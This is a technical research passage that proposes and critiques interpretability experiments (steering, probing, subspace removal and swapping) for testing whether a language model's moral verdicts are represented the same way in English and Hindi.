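A cross-language version needs every kind of pair in every language, and translating the English pairs word for word would not work. In English, "comforting a crying child" and "mocking a crying child" differ only in the verb, while in Hindi, "रोते हुए बच्चे को दिलासा देना" (comforting a crying child) and "रोते हुए बच्चे का मज़ाक उड़ाना" (mocking a crying child) also differ in the word after "child" (को or का). Researchers therefore have to write and match new pairs in each language, so that the two phrases in a pair have the same number of tokens.

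They also need annotators who speak each language, because different societies can put the same standard in different categories. Failing to greet an older relative may be bad manners to English-speaking annotators and a moral failing to Hindi-speaking ones. The main comparison should use only pairs that both groups put in the same category. The other pairs can be used to test separately whether the model's categories follow the language.

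The cue needs the most care because Hindi puts its verb "है" after the adjective. Without a cue, the English prompt ends in "is", but the Hindi prompt would end with the phrase itself. Liga and colleagues also tried asking whether the phrase is good or bad, and the located heads mattered there too. Researchers can use that question in both languages, add "morally" or a non-moral cue to it, and end every prompt with the same tokens.

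In Hindi, "नैतिक रूप से" (morally), "सामाजिक रूप से" (socially) and "तार्किक रूप से" (logically) all end in the same two words, "रूप से". If a sentence-completion prompt ends with one of these phrases, the last token would be the same for all three. A feature that detects "morally" at the last position in English might not activate there in Hindi, which could look like evidence that the model makes a separate moral judgment in each language. Researchers should also read the features at "नैतिक".

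They should also vary the language of the cue independently of the language of the case, for example by pairing a Hindi phrase with an English question that contains "morally". A component that becomes active for either cue, but not without one, is a shared cue detector. The cue could also cause a gap between English and Hindi if "नैतिक रूप से" sounds more formal than "morally" and fits fewer everyday cases. In English, adding "morally" raised the median preference from 0.71 to 1.00 on moral pairs, left it at about 0.69 on the other norms, and lowered it from 0.64 to 0.37 on descriptive pairs.

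With these materials, researchers can locate heads in English and measure their share of the effect in Hindi. Each copy takes place between two Hindi prompts, so the language signal does not interfere. The possible outcomes are:

| What the languages share | Hindi moral pairs, with cue | Hindi pairs about other norms, with cue | Both kinds, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation specific to morality | Large share | Small share | Large only for moral pairs |
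| General evaluation | Large share | Large share | Large for both |
| A cue detector | Large share | Large share | Near that of random heads |
| Nothing | Near that of random heads | Near that of random heads | Near that of random heads |

The same control applies to copying between languages. In an invented example, a Hindi donor has 0.80 of the effect of an English donor on moral pairs and 0.76 on pairs about other norms. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 1.05, so the model shares moral evaluation between the languages about as much as it shares evaluation by other norms. If the ratio for other norms were only 0.20, the result would be 4, which would suggest that moral evaluation transfers much more than the other kinds. The researchers would then have to rule out that the model understands the Hindi pairs about etiquette or aesthetics less well.

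## Using a moral direction found in one language to change verdicts in another

A copied hidden state contains information about its language as well as its verdict, so patching needs many control donors. Steering avoids much of this problem. Researchers extract a direction for approval from English prompts, add it while the model answers in Hindi, and see whether the Hindi verdict shifts. The direction is the average state for approved English cases minus the average for condemned ones, so whatever all English states have in common cancels. Topic and wording cancel only if the approved and condemned cases otherwise match, so researchers use contrasting pairs, such as comforting and mocking the same crying child.

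### The procedure

1. **Extract.** Run the pairs in English and, separately, comparable pairs in Hindi. Save the last-token state after each layer and compute one direction per layer for each language. "Acceptable" should be X as often as Y, or the direction will partly mean "print X".
2. **Match sizes.** To steer Hindi runs, scale the English direction to the length of the Hindi one. Draw a set of random directions of the same length.
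3. **Steer.** Take Hindi test cases that are not translations of any extraction pair. Add each direction at a middle layer, at several positive and negative strengths, and record the change in the verdict score.
4. **Swap the languages.** Steer English runs with the Hindi direction and compare it with the English one.

Step 3 needs several steering strengths because stronger steering can have a weaker effect. *The Straight and Narrow* reports a steering experiment within one language, in which GPT-5 judged whether the model's continuations were virtuous. For the loyalty direction, the share judged virtuous was 58% without steering, 69% at strength 1 and 61% at strength 2.

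In an invented example, the model gives a verdict score of −0.4 in Hindi to a theft committed for a dying child. Researchers add each moral direction at the same layer and strength.

| Direction added to the Hindi run | Verdict score | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.4 | |
| English approval | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Hindi approval | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Random (typical size of shift) | −0.3 or −0.5 | 0.1 |

The transfer ratio from the patching experiments works here too, with directions in place of donors:

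transfer ratio = shift from the other language's direction / shift from the local direction = 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67

Random directions push the score up about as often as down, so researchers should report the typical size of these shifts as the noise level instead of subtracting their average. An English shift of 0.6 is well above the noise level of 0.1. If the English shift had been 0.15, the ratio of 0.17 would have meant almost nothing.

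Comparing against random vectors can change how a result is interpreted. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) tests vectors meant to help a model work in a particular language. A language's own vector gave an average score of 65.87, the vector of the most similar language gave 63.59, and random vectors gave 62.43. The vector of the least similar language gave 62.10, slightly worse than random. The most similar language's vector beat random vectors by only 1.16 points, so its score would look like better transfer without that comparison.

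### What a ratio of 0.67 would show

If the model judged separately in each language and represented its Hindi verdicts differently from its English ones, the English direction should change Hindi verdicts little more than a random direction would. A ratio of 0.67 would count against that. It would also count against the strict version of the conversion hypothesis, under which English directions should work in Hindi at least as well as Hindi ones, giving a ratio of 1 or more.

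The cross-language ratio can fall below 1 because of noise alone, since both directions are estimated from a limited number of pairs and a noisier estimate steers less well. Researchers can estimate the size of this effect by splitting the Hindi pairs in half, extracting a direction from each half, and steering with each. If one half's direction has only 0.8 of the other's effect, a cross-language ratio of 0.67 should be compared with 0.8 rather than 1.

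What the result shows also depends on the layer. As with patching, an effect in late layers may show only that the two languages store verdicts in the same format. An effect in earlier layers is more informative, but the researcher has still added the direction artificially, and the model might not reach its Hindi verdicts that way on its own. Finding out which parts of the model the verdict depends on requires removal tests.

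The ratio alone also can't show whether the direction is specifically moral. Liga and colleagues raised English moral evaluations with a vector built entirely from non-moral pairs, so an English "moral" direction that works in Hindi may represent good and bad in general. To check this, researchers can build a second direction from pairs about etiquette or prudence and compute its ratio on the same Hindi cases.

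### Recognising values across languages

Earlier work on values mostly tested something easier, whether a direction from one language can be used to detect a value in another. In *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024; not the group that built C-Voices) studied seven concepts: commonsense morality, deontology, utilitarianism, fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. They translated English datasets into 15 other languages with Google Translate and used three model families: LLaMA2-chat, trained mostly on English; Qwen-chat, trained mostly on Chinese and English; and BLOOMZ, whose training data is more balanced.

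For each concept and language they averaged the differences between positive and negative texts to get a direction v. A direction recognises the concept in a new pair of texts if

v · (state for the positive text) > v · (state for the negative text)

and its accuracy is the share of pairs for which this holds. They counted a transfer from one language to another as successful if the foreign direction was at least as accurate as the local one.

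In the LLaMA2 and Qwen models, concepts transferred mainly from the languages with the most training data to those with less. Transfer in BLOOMZ was more even, except that it remained one-way for the model's rarest languages. This pattern could arise because a model organises its values around its dominant language, or because the directions for rarer languages are poorly estimated. If a model handles Chichewa badly and the Chichewa text is machine-translated, the resulting direction will be noisy and work badly in every language, so a clean English direction can work better even on Chichewa text. Xu, Dong and colleagues report a check suggesting that a language's own accuracy does not fully determine transfer, but they caution that unobserved factors may bias their findings.

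These tests read the model's state without changing it. They show that a direction found in English separates fair from unfair statements in Vietnamese, but not whether moving the state along that direction would change an answer in Vietnamese.

### An asymmetry between English and Chinese

*The Straight and Narrow* also used probes to study transfer, with English and Chinese sentences in Llama 3.1. Its researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write pairs of sentences with the same opening and contrasting endings, for example an animal-shelter visitor who either volunteers out of compassion or ignores the animals. Each sentence belonged to one of ten categories, the virtue and the vice of each of five moral foundations. For each language they trained ten probes, each of which learned to tell one category from the other nine, and then tried every probe on the other language. They measured asymmetry as

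δ = accuracy of the English probe on Chinese − accuracy of the Chinese probe on English

| Category | δ | Probe that transferred better | The researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty, vice | −0.29 | Chinese | Chinese ideas of betrayal also cover collective and filial duty |
| Care | −0.28 | Chinese | The Confucian concept of *ren* (仁) is broader than avoiding harm |
| Authority, virtue | +0.22 | English | English has a general idea of rank, Chinese a more specific one of filial piety |
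| Sanctity, virtue | +0.30 | English | English training text covers many religions |

The Chinese probe also did better on fairness as a virtue. In the other four categories the absolute value of δ was below 0.06. A small δ can occur when transfer is good in both directions, as it was for sanctity as a vice, or poor in both, as it was for fairness and authority as vices and for loyalty as a virtue.

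The cultural explanations are plausible, and with hundreds of sentences per category the larger gaps are unlikely to be sampling noise. But the measure can also create an asymmetry when the sentences in one language are easier to classify. Suppose the English probe scores 0.60 on Chinese sentences and the Chinese probe scores 0.88 on English ones, so that δ is −0.28. If the local probes score 0.65 on Chinese and 0.93 on English, each foreign probe falls 0.05 short of the local one, and the transfer is symmetric. Subtracting the local probe's accuracy, as Xu, Dong and colleagues did, corrects for this.

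The English and Chinese sentences also came from different dictionaries of moral words, and the compilers of the Chinese one designed it to include specifically Chinese concepts. One Chinese example of loyalty is an official who refuses bribes, which would count as fairness under the English scheme. An English loyalty probe could therefore miss this example even if the model represents loyalty the same way in both languages. The Chinese set was also much larger, with 11,014 sentences against 4,208. The extra training data might have helped the Chinese probes, which would fit the results for care and loyalty, but it cannot explain why English probes did better on sanctity and authority.

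Data quality adds further doubt. No one checked the generated sentences on a large scale, and a probe that had to choose among all ten categories was right only 65.6% of the time in English and about 63% in Chinese, though guessing would give 10%. The probe also tended to confuse authority with loyalty, two of the foundations on which the cultural explanation relies. A fairer test would train on the same sentences in both languages, half originally English and half originally Chinese, each translated into the other language. If care still transferred better from Chinese, the word lists could not be the reason.

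Asymmetric transfer also occurs where culture can hardly matter. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) studies models that send each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks, and steers this routing towards the pattern of a dominant language. Steering towards English improved performance by 1.9% on average, and steering towards Chinese by 0.7%. Steering towards English helped French, Spanish and Swahili, which share its script, but not Japanese, which improved with steering towards Chinese. If a moral direction transfers unequally between English and Hindi, that asymmetry would therefore need to be compared with the asymmetry of a non-moral direction between the same two languages.

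### Why similar directions are weak evidence

A quicker check than steering is to compute the cosine similarity between the English and Hindi directions, and it is tempting to treat a high value as proof of a shared judgment. But the verdict depends on only some of what a direction contains. For a small push, the change in the verdict score is approximately

shift = α (g · v)

where v is the direction, α its strength, and g records how strongly the Hindi verdict score responds to a move along each coordinate of the hidden state. The transfer ratio is then (g · v(English)) / (g · v(Hindi)), and the cosine between the two directions does not determine it.

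An example with two coordinates illustrates this. Suppose the Hindi verdict depends only on the first coordinate, and the second tracks something irrelevant, such as formality. Let the Hindi direction be (1, 3).

| English direction | Cosine with the Hindi direction | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 0.95 | 0 |
| (1, −3) | −0.80 | 1 |

The first English direction has no effect on the Hindi verdicts even though it is nearly parallel to the Hindi direction, while the second works perfectly despite pointing nearly the opposite way. Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, and the cosine between unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. A cosine of 0.2 between the two languages' directions would therefore be very unlikely to be due to chance, but the transfer ratio could still have almost any value.

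Real models show the same separation in both forms. In LLaMA2-chat-7B, Xu, Dong and colleagues found that the English value directions were relatively unlike those of other languages, while the other languages resembled one another. English directions nevertheless recognised values well in the other languages. (Similarity between languages was highest in the middle layers, so a figure from a single layer can mislead as well.)

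Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, found that closely aligned directions can still transfer poorly between languages. They built sentiment directions from lists of positive and negative words and used them to make three small models continue neutral sentences more positively or negatively. In Llama 3.2 3B, the directions for different languages were closely aligned, but the English direction succeeded in only 4.7% of Javanese continuations, compared with 66.4% of English ones. A continuation counted as a success only if it had the right sentiment and was in the right language, and only 30% of the steered Javanese continuations were still in Javanese.

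Part of the trouble was the length of the directions. In all three models, a sentiment direction from English or Chinese words was much longer than one from Javanese words. In Gemma 3 4B, a direction averaged over 11 languages was about two and a half times as long as the Javanese one (roughly 5,000 against 2,000). Steering at full strength often made the text incoherent, and Laurent and colleagues suggest that the long vectors pushed the compact Javanese states outside their normal range. Step 2 matches lengths because an English direction could otherwise fail in Hindi just because it was too long, and an experimenter might conclude that the model evaluates separately in the two languages.

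A sentiment direction averaged over languages worked better than the English one in some cases. With Gemma 3, the success rate rose from 54.7% with the English direction to 60.7% with the multilingual one in Basque, and from 54.6% to 58.9% in Hausa. With Qwen 3 in Chinese, it fell from 53.4% to 48.0%. The word lists were automatic translations of an English list and kept its ratings, so the multilingual direction is based on English ratings applied to words in 11 languages. A moral direction averaged over translated English dilemmas would have the same limitation.

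### Steering with Chinese value directions

Xu and colleagues, the C-Voices team, came closest to steering moral choices across languages. For each of twelve Chinese social values, they subtracted a model's average internal state for options that sacrifice the value from its average for options that uphold it, and scaled the result to length one. They added this direction to the model's internal state in the half of the layers where the two averages were furthest apart. Directions learned from Chinese raised the models' ratings of the value-upholding option on test sets in each of five other languages. They conclude that the models' representations of values are partly shared across languages.

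This is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than the probes. Its weakness is that most unsteered ratings were already between 80 and 94 out of an apparent maximum of 100, which left little room for steering to raise them. The team's main steering experiment, in four languages, shows the effect of this ceiling.

| Model and language | Rating before steering | Gain | Share of the possible gain |
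|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Chinese | 63.6 | 19.9 | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 89.0 | 5.6 | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B, English | 93.7 | 3.2 | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Russian | 81.7 | 18.1 | 99% |

Steering gained six times as many points for Mistral-7B in Chinese as for Qwen3-8B in English, but the two gains were about equal as shares of the possible gain. A transfer ratio would also be uninformative near the ceiling, because a strong direction from the same language and a weaker one from another language would both bring the rating to just under 100. The figures don't quite fit a maximum of 100 either, since a rival method's reported gain of 24.7 for Llama in Russian would take its rating to 106.

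The team's other measure, the probability of choosing the value-upholding option over its rival, had more room to rise. In Qwen3-8B it started near 62% in all four languages and rose by 5.6 points in Chinese, 7.3 in English, 7.9 in Russian and 9.3 in Japanese. The gains varied widely between values. In Japanese, the rule of law gained 29 points and freedom fewer than five. But the weaknesses of the C-Voices format also affect the steering results. A direction that merely favoured option A would raise the choice probabilities, and one that made a model more agreeable about everything would raise the ratings.

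Both problems have simple remedies. Researchers can swap the options in half of the items and ask for ratings of both options. They can subtract the direction as well as add it, because a rating of 90 can still fall a long way, and they can use verdict scores, which have no upper limit. The study's four baselines were the unsteered model and three other methods of choosing what to steer, so adding a random direction of the same length would be useful. Applying directions from the other languages to Chinese would be useful too.

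### A comparison with logic

Logic is a useful comparison because the right answer is the same in every language. *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?* (Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) studies syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Models often call a syllogism valid because its conclusion sounds true. The paper translates English syllogisms into nine languages, including German and Telugu, and steers the models using only components fitted on English.

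Their simplest method computes the average state for valid English syllogisms and for invalid ones. For each new syllogism, a probe trained on English guesses whether it is valid, and the method moves the model's state towards the matching average:

h ← h + α (average state for the guessed class − h)

The table shows accuracy averaged over the nine languages other than English.

| Model | Without steering | With steering | English-trained probe |
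|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.3% | 83.4% | 87.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.4% | 82.3% | 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1% | 71.6% | 80.6% |

When the probe classified a syllogism correctly, the steered models gave the right answer at least 97% of the time. So states from English can control a model's answers in Bengali or Swahili. Fluency fell only slightly, with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rising by about 2%. But the steering made the model output the probe's classification of each syllogism as valid or invalid, so the model's own way of judging validity in Swahili could still differ from its way in English.

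A moral version of this method would be harder to interpret. An English-trained probe would first classify a Hindi case as acceptable or not, and steering would then make the model's verdict match that classification. The Hindi verdicts would move towards the English ones even if the model evaluated cases quite differently in Hindi. The difference-in-means procedure adds the same direction to every case, so its result doesn't depend on a probe's classifications.

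Maraia and colleagues also trained networks to convert the state of an ordinary English syllogism into the state of its abstract form ("all X are Y"). These were less reliable across languages. In Mistral 7B, one network raised accuracy in English from 64.0% to 84.1% but lowered it in the other languages from 60.1% to 55.7%. On the cases the probe got right, a simpler linear conversion was correct 82% of the time in English and 76% in the other languages. The researchers attribute the difference to the networks overfitting the English data. So when a complicated intervention fails to transfer, researchers should try a plain direction before concluding that the languages don't share the computation. Maraia and colleagues fitted no directions on the other nine languages, so their study provides no transfer ratio, even for logic.

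### The missing moral test

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, from March 2026, describes a steering experiment that could be extended to a second language. It used only English prompts, which the researchers note may miss moral nuances that differ between languages. They took dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages, and wrote variants with changed details, such as making the hostages "your family". These variants made nearly all of the 22 models they tested more willing to break the rule. From the difference between the two versions, they extracted a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that made the model more or less responsive to such details, and tested it on 32 unseen scenarios at strengths from −5 to 5. After each addition they rescaled the hidden state to its original length, which is another way to limit the size problem that Laurent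 and colleagues met.

The family direction would be a good one to test in Hindi, because it concerns an obligation whose importance may differ between societies. The method would need to weight scenarios equally in both languages. The researchers gave more weight to scenarios where the added detail had moved the model's choice further. If they did this separately in each language, the English and Hindi directions would come from different mixtures of scenarios, and a low transfer ratio could be due to that difference.

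## Removing or swapping what two languages share

Steering shows only that a direction can change a verdict. To test whether the model depends on the direction, researchers remove it and check whether the verdicts get worse. They have run removal and swapping tests across languages on grammar, arithmetic and mathematical reasoning, but apparently not on moral verdicts.

### Removing an English verdict from a Hindi run

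The verdict may occupy several directions at once, which together form a subspace. To find it in English, researchers can sort English cases by verdict score into nine groups, from firmly condemned to firmly approved, and average the last-token states in each group. The main directions in which the nine averages differ make up the subspace, which can have at most eight dimensions. (Two groups, approved and condemned, would give only one direction, the one used for steering.) They then run the Hindi cases and change each last-token state at the same layer:

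h ← h − B Bᵀ(h − μ)

The columns of B are the English directions, which are perpendicular unit vectors, and μ is the average Hindi state. The formula replaces the part of a Hindi state that lies in the English subspace with the same part of μ. This removes the differences between cases within that subspace, but the result still looks like a Hindi state. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026) used this formula on small bilingual models.

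Removing what the two languages share should pull the scores of approved and condemned cases towards each other, so the average verdict score may not change. The effect appears as a smaller gap between the two groups' averages. For example, if approved Hindi cases average 1.5 and condemned ones −2.5, the gap is 4.0.

| Subspace removed from the Hindi runs | Remaining gap | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi verdict subspace | 0.8 | 80% |
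| English verdict subspace | 1.4 | 65% |
| Random subspace of the same size (typical draw) | 3.8 | 5% |

The English subspace does about four fifths of the damage that the Hindi one does. If the random subspace had also done 65%, the result would mean nothing. According to *Amnesic Probing* (2020), an early study of this kind, there is no evidence that the model uses a property if removing random directions does as much harm as removing the directions that encode it. One random draw is not enough, because results can vary widely between draws. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Keeping only three random directions of the hidden state sometimes preserved the original accuracy and sometimes left it far lower.

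*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes a further check, restoring the missing information to see whether performance recovers. In the moral test, researchers could restore only the average component of the approved or condemned Hindi cases. If the gap returns, the removal destroyed the verdict rather than just breaking the model.

### Grammar features shared by many languages

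Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, removed what languages share in Llama 3 and Aya 23, two models with eight billion parameters each. For each of 23 languages, they trained probes to detect grammatical properties, such as number, gender and tense, from the middle layer. They then used sparse autoencoders to find the 32 features that most influenced each probe. Two languages shared up to half of these features for the same property. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

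They called a feature multilingual if it made the list in at least two languages. Removing all multilingual features from Llama 3 cut the probes' accuracy to 61% on average, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter cut it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop.

Brinkmann and colleagues measured how removing shared features affected their probes, not the model's output, and they noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on what the model wrote. To test the output, they had Llama 3 translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they set a single shared feature to a multiple of its highest normal value. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely disturbed the other properties. But changing some properties took more than one feature, and the right strength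 depended on the language. Because this experiment steered the features instead of removing them, the study contains no direct evidence that the model needs them to produce correct grammar. A moral version of the study should remove the shared features and measure the effect on the model's verdict score.

### Two languages that share a space but not its meaning

Riemenschneider and Frank measured damage to the model's own answers, using networks small enough to understand. Each network had one layer and learned to add numbers from 0 to 112 in two artificial languages with no tokens in common. Sums wrapped around at 113, as hours do on a clock, so 5 + 108 = 0. In each of 20 networks, they found the eight-dimensional subspace that carried the answer in one language, removed it, and tested the network on additions it had not seen in training. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy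 fell after the removal.

| Subspace removed | Before the neurons | At the final state |
|---|---|---|
| The tested language's own | 95.8 | 99.2 |
| The other language's | 92.8 | 98.9 |
| The tested language's, from a separately trained network | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Shared evaluation predicts this result, which held with every control in place. But the directions inside the subspace did not mean the same thing in the two languages. When Riemenschneider and Frank used one language's number symbols to read a state from the other, they got the right number 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% for guessing.

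Addition alone did not push the networks to match numbers across the two languages, because every sum stays true under any of 12,656 relabellings. For example, doubling every number in one language turns 2 + 3 = 5 into 4 + 6 = 10. When the networks also learned subtraction, zero began to match across the languages, because a number minus itself is zero however the others are relabelled. When they learned to pick the larger of two numbers, which fixes the order, the two languages' directions for all the numbers became similar (average cosine 0.84, up from 0.02).

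The mismatch affected what the networks could carry over from one language to the other. Riemenschneider and Frank trained a classifier to detect a given sum in one language and tested it in the other. For networks trained on addition and subtraction, the classifier was right 81% of the time for sums of zero and 52% for sums of one, compared with 50% for guessing.

Removing an English verdict subspace could therefore ruin Hindi verdicts even if the direction that represents approval in English represents something else in Hindi. Such a complete mismatch is unlikely in a large model trained on natural languages, which have shared names, parallel texts and many more relations between concepts. But Riemenschneider and Frank expect alignment to be uneven in these models too, and weaker for rarely mentioned things and for languages with less training text. A removal test therefore needs to be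 paired with a swapping test, which checks whether the shared subspace has the same content in both languages.

### Learning which part of a state to swap

Copying a whole hidden state moves the topic, the language and the verdict together, whereas distributed alignment search swaps only the part that carries one variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) because networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so no single group of neurons holds it.

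A network with two hidden neurons shows why swapping a single neuron can fail. The network has to report whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. It stores the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, adds its two neurons together, and answers "true" if the sum exceeds 1.8. For inputs (0, 1) the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94, which sum to 0.60, so the answer is "false". For (1, 1) they hold 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, so the answer is "true". Swapping the first input from the second run into the first run should give "true", but copying only the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is "false". If researchers first rotate both states back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate equals the first input. They can then swap that coordinate, rotate the result forward again, and get the right answer.

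In a large model nobody knows the rotation in advance, so the method learns it:

1. Choose a layer, a token and the number of dimensions to swap.
2. Collect pairs of runs that differ in the variable, such as an approved and a condemned case, and write down the answer that the target run should give after the swap.
3. Rotate both hidden states, overwrite the chosen coordinates of the target state with those of the source state, rotate back, and let the model finish.
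4. Compare the answer with the expected one, adjust the rotation to reduce the error, and repeat. The model's own weights never change.
5. On new pairs, count how often the answer follows the source run.

Geiger and colleagues also showed that a perfect score from swapping a subspace can mislead researchers about what it holds. They studied a BERT model that decided whether one sentence follows from another when a single word differs, as with "taxi" and "car". A subspace of 256 dimensions seemed to encode whether the first word implies the second, and swapping it worked every time. They then learned a second rotation inside that subspace and found that it split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. The model had stored both words there but not yet the relation between them. A subspace that transfers moral verdicts could likewise contain only the information a judgment depends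 on, such as who was harmed and whether the act was deliberate. If so, the evaluation takes place in later layers, and researchers should look for it there.

### Training in one language and testing in another

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, used distributed alignment search across 15 languages and four models with one to three and a half billion parameters. They learned a single direction at a time, which reduces the swap to

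h(target) ← h(target) + [(h(source) − h(target)) · a] a

where a is the learned direction, of length one. From English pairs such as "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are", they learned a direction that switches the verb between "is" and "are". Then they kept it fixed and swapped along it between two Italian runs, one about a man and one about several men, to see whether the verb changed from "è" to "sono". They did the same for the gender of pronouns and for embedded questions such as "I know what she saw".

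Directions from one language worked in others significantly better than the controls did. One control paired the same sentences with unrelated words as answers, and another applied each direction to the wrong construction. For verb agreement and embedded questions, the directions also worked with new answer words, so they were probably not just links between translated words.

Transfer weakened at all nine sentence positions as the grammars of the two languages grew further apart. In the one model with public training data, transfer was stronger both to and from languages whose grammar is typical of the group, and this typicality mattered more than the amount of training text in each language. The correlations rest on 7 to 13 languages. Hindi was not among the 15 languages, and a good result for English and Italian would be a poor guide to English and Hindi. Moral verdicts may also depend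 on some difference between languages other than grammar, so a moral test needs several language pairs.

To apply this design to moral verdicts, researchers could learn a direction from English pairs about comforting and mocking a child, then swap the model's activations along that direction between an approved and a condemned Hindi case. The Hindi source run determines how far the activations move, so researchers don't need to choose a steering strength. The direction must stay fixed after the English training, because Zhou and colleagues found that a rotation fitted between two languages can connect even models that share no parameters.

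Boguraev and colleagues caution that the method does not show the whole mechanism. Arabic, for example, has a special form for exactly two, and an English direction for singular and plural would not show how a model handles it. Similarly, an English approval direction might change Hindi verdicts but still miss a distinction the model makes only in Hindi.

### Swapping features in written reasoning

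*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* used swaps for the opposite purpose, to find cases where a swap changes nothing. Five models with up to four billion parameters solved school mathematics problems in six languages. For each model, the researchers kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six, which left 60 to 202. At matching points in the model's reasoning in two languages, they took the sparse autoencoder features active in both, replaced their values in one run with those from the other, and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities shifted. If the features mean the same thing in both languages, the shift should be small.

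A small shift can also mean that the model ignores the features. To check this, the researchers swapped in values from a different problem and values shuffled among the features. In 25 of 28 comparisons, these disrupted the model more than values from the same problem in another language. One exception was in Gemma 3 4B, where any two problems shared about 90% of their active features.

The share of common features varied enormously between models.

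| Model | Active features common to two languages |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | 11–62%, rising with depth |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% |

Boguraev and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 3B and found that its grammar directions did transfer between languages. Both findings can be true, since one concerns single grammatical choices and the other long passages of reasoning, and an autoencoder may split one shared direction into different features for different languages. So low feature overlap on moral prompts would not be enough to conclude that a model makes a separate moral judgment in each language.

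The researchers also trained a second autoencoder to produce similar features for the same problem in every language. The two languages' features became more similar at nearly every layer, but swaps became less disruptive per feature at only 39 of 78. The most consistently shared features marked the end of an answer or the phrase that introduces one. On moral prompts, these features might signal that a verdict is coming without affecting which verdict it is.

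### What the outcomes would mean for moral verdicts

Removal and swapping are most informative together. In the table, English supplies the subspace and Hindi is the test language.

| Removing the English subspace | Swapping along it between Hindi runs | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Damages Hindi verdicts about as much as removing the Hindi subspace | Hindi verdict follows the source run | Both languages use the same representation of the verdict, and it means the same in each |
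| Damages Hindi verdicts about as much | Hindi verdict does not follow | The languages share a space but arrange it differently, as in the arithmetic networks, or the removal broke answering in general |
| Does no more than a random subspace | Hindi verdict does not follow | Separate evaluation becomes more likely, if removing the Hindi subspace does cause damage |
| Does no more than a random subspace | Hindi verdict follows | The direction can move the verdict, but the model has another route to it |

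Researchers can distinguish the two interpretations of the second row by asking the model factual questions about the same Hindi cases after the removal. The first row doesn't show whether the model computes the verdict with the same components in both languages or only stores it in the same place, so researchers also need to ablate the attention heads that produce the English verdicts while the model processes the Hindi cases.

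Partial damage is the most likely outcome and the hardest to interpret. It may only mean that the researchers removed too few dimensions. In the arithmetic networks, removing two of the other language's directions before the neurons lowered accuracy by 30 points, four by 60, eight by 93 and sixteen by 99, although the sharing was nearly complete. The researchers therefore need to remove English subspaces of several sizes and compare each with a Hindi subspace of the same size. If the English subspace does only half the damage at every size, the model may use a shared part and a Hindi part for every case, or it may share its evaluation of only some cases. A procedure from Li and colleagues can distinguish these two possibilities. They keep only inputs that the model handles correctly, group the ones that can be swapped with one another in both directions, and train a classifier to predict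 the groups from properties of the inputs.

Removing the English subspace might ruin Hindi verdicts while removing the Hindi subspace leaves English ones intact. This asymmetry would fit the conversion hypothesis, but it would also fit a model in which English has several routes to a verdict and Hindi uses one of them. The researchers may also have estimated the Hindi subspace badly, in which case removing it would do little harm to Hindi verdicts either. Even a real asymmetry need not reflect a privileged language. Of the 20 arithmetic networks that learned only subtraction, nine matched zero correctly from one language to the other but not in reverse, and the direction that worked did not depend on which language the network had mastered first. Researchers would need to find the same asymmetry in several separately trained models before attributing it to English.

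## Changing the language signal and the culture signal separately

Even if removal and swapping show that English and Hindi use the same verdict subspace, the model may still judge a case differently in the two languages. A dilemma about a daughter who stops supporting her parents leaves out details such as where the family lives, whether the parents have a pension and what their neighbours expect. Under the hypothesis of one shared evaluation with different inputs, the model assumes an Indian setting when it reads Hindi and an American one when it reads English, so it applies the same evaluation to two different cases.

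Prompting a model in a particular language does not always make it answer according to the culture associated with that language. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", which is the usual colour there. The model could give the Japanese answer, but using Japanese alone did not elicit it.

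The evidence on moral material is mixed. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, making the circumstances explicit shrank the gaps between languages to the size seen in scenarios with no institutional content. Thai ratings were relatively permissive for ambiguous scenarios but much more restrictive for explicit ones, a reversal that no other language showed. A constant difference in strictness would have persisted under explicit wording, so these results fit a difference in assumptions better. But *One Model, Many Morals* found that a scenario's moral vocabulary predicted verdicts differently in each language, and that these patterns only partly matched those of human cultures. To separate the effects of language and culture, researchers need to change the language while keeping the society fixed, and vice versa.

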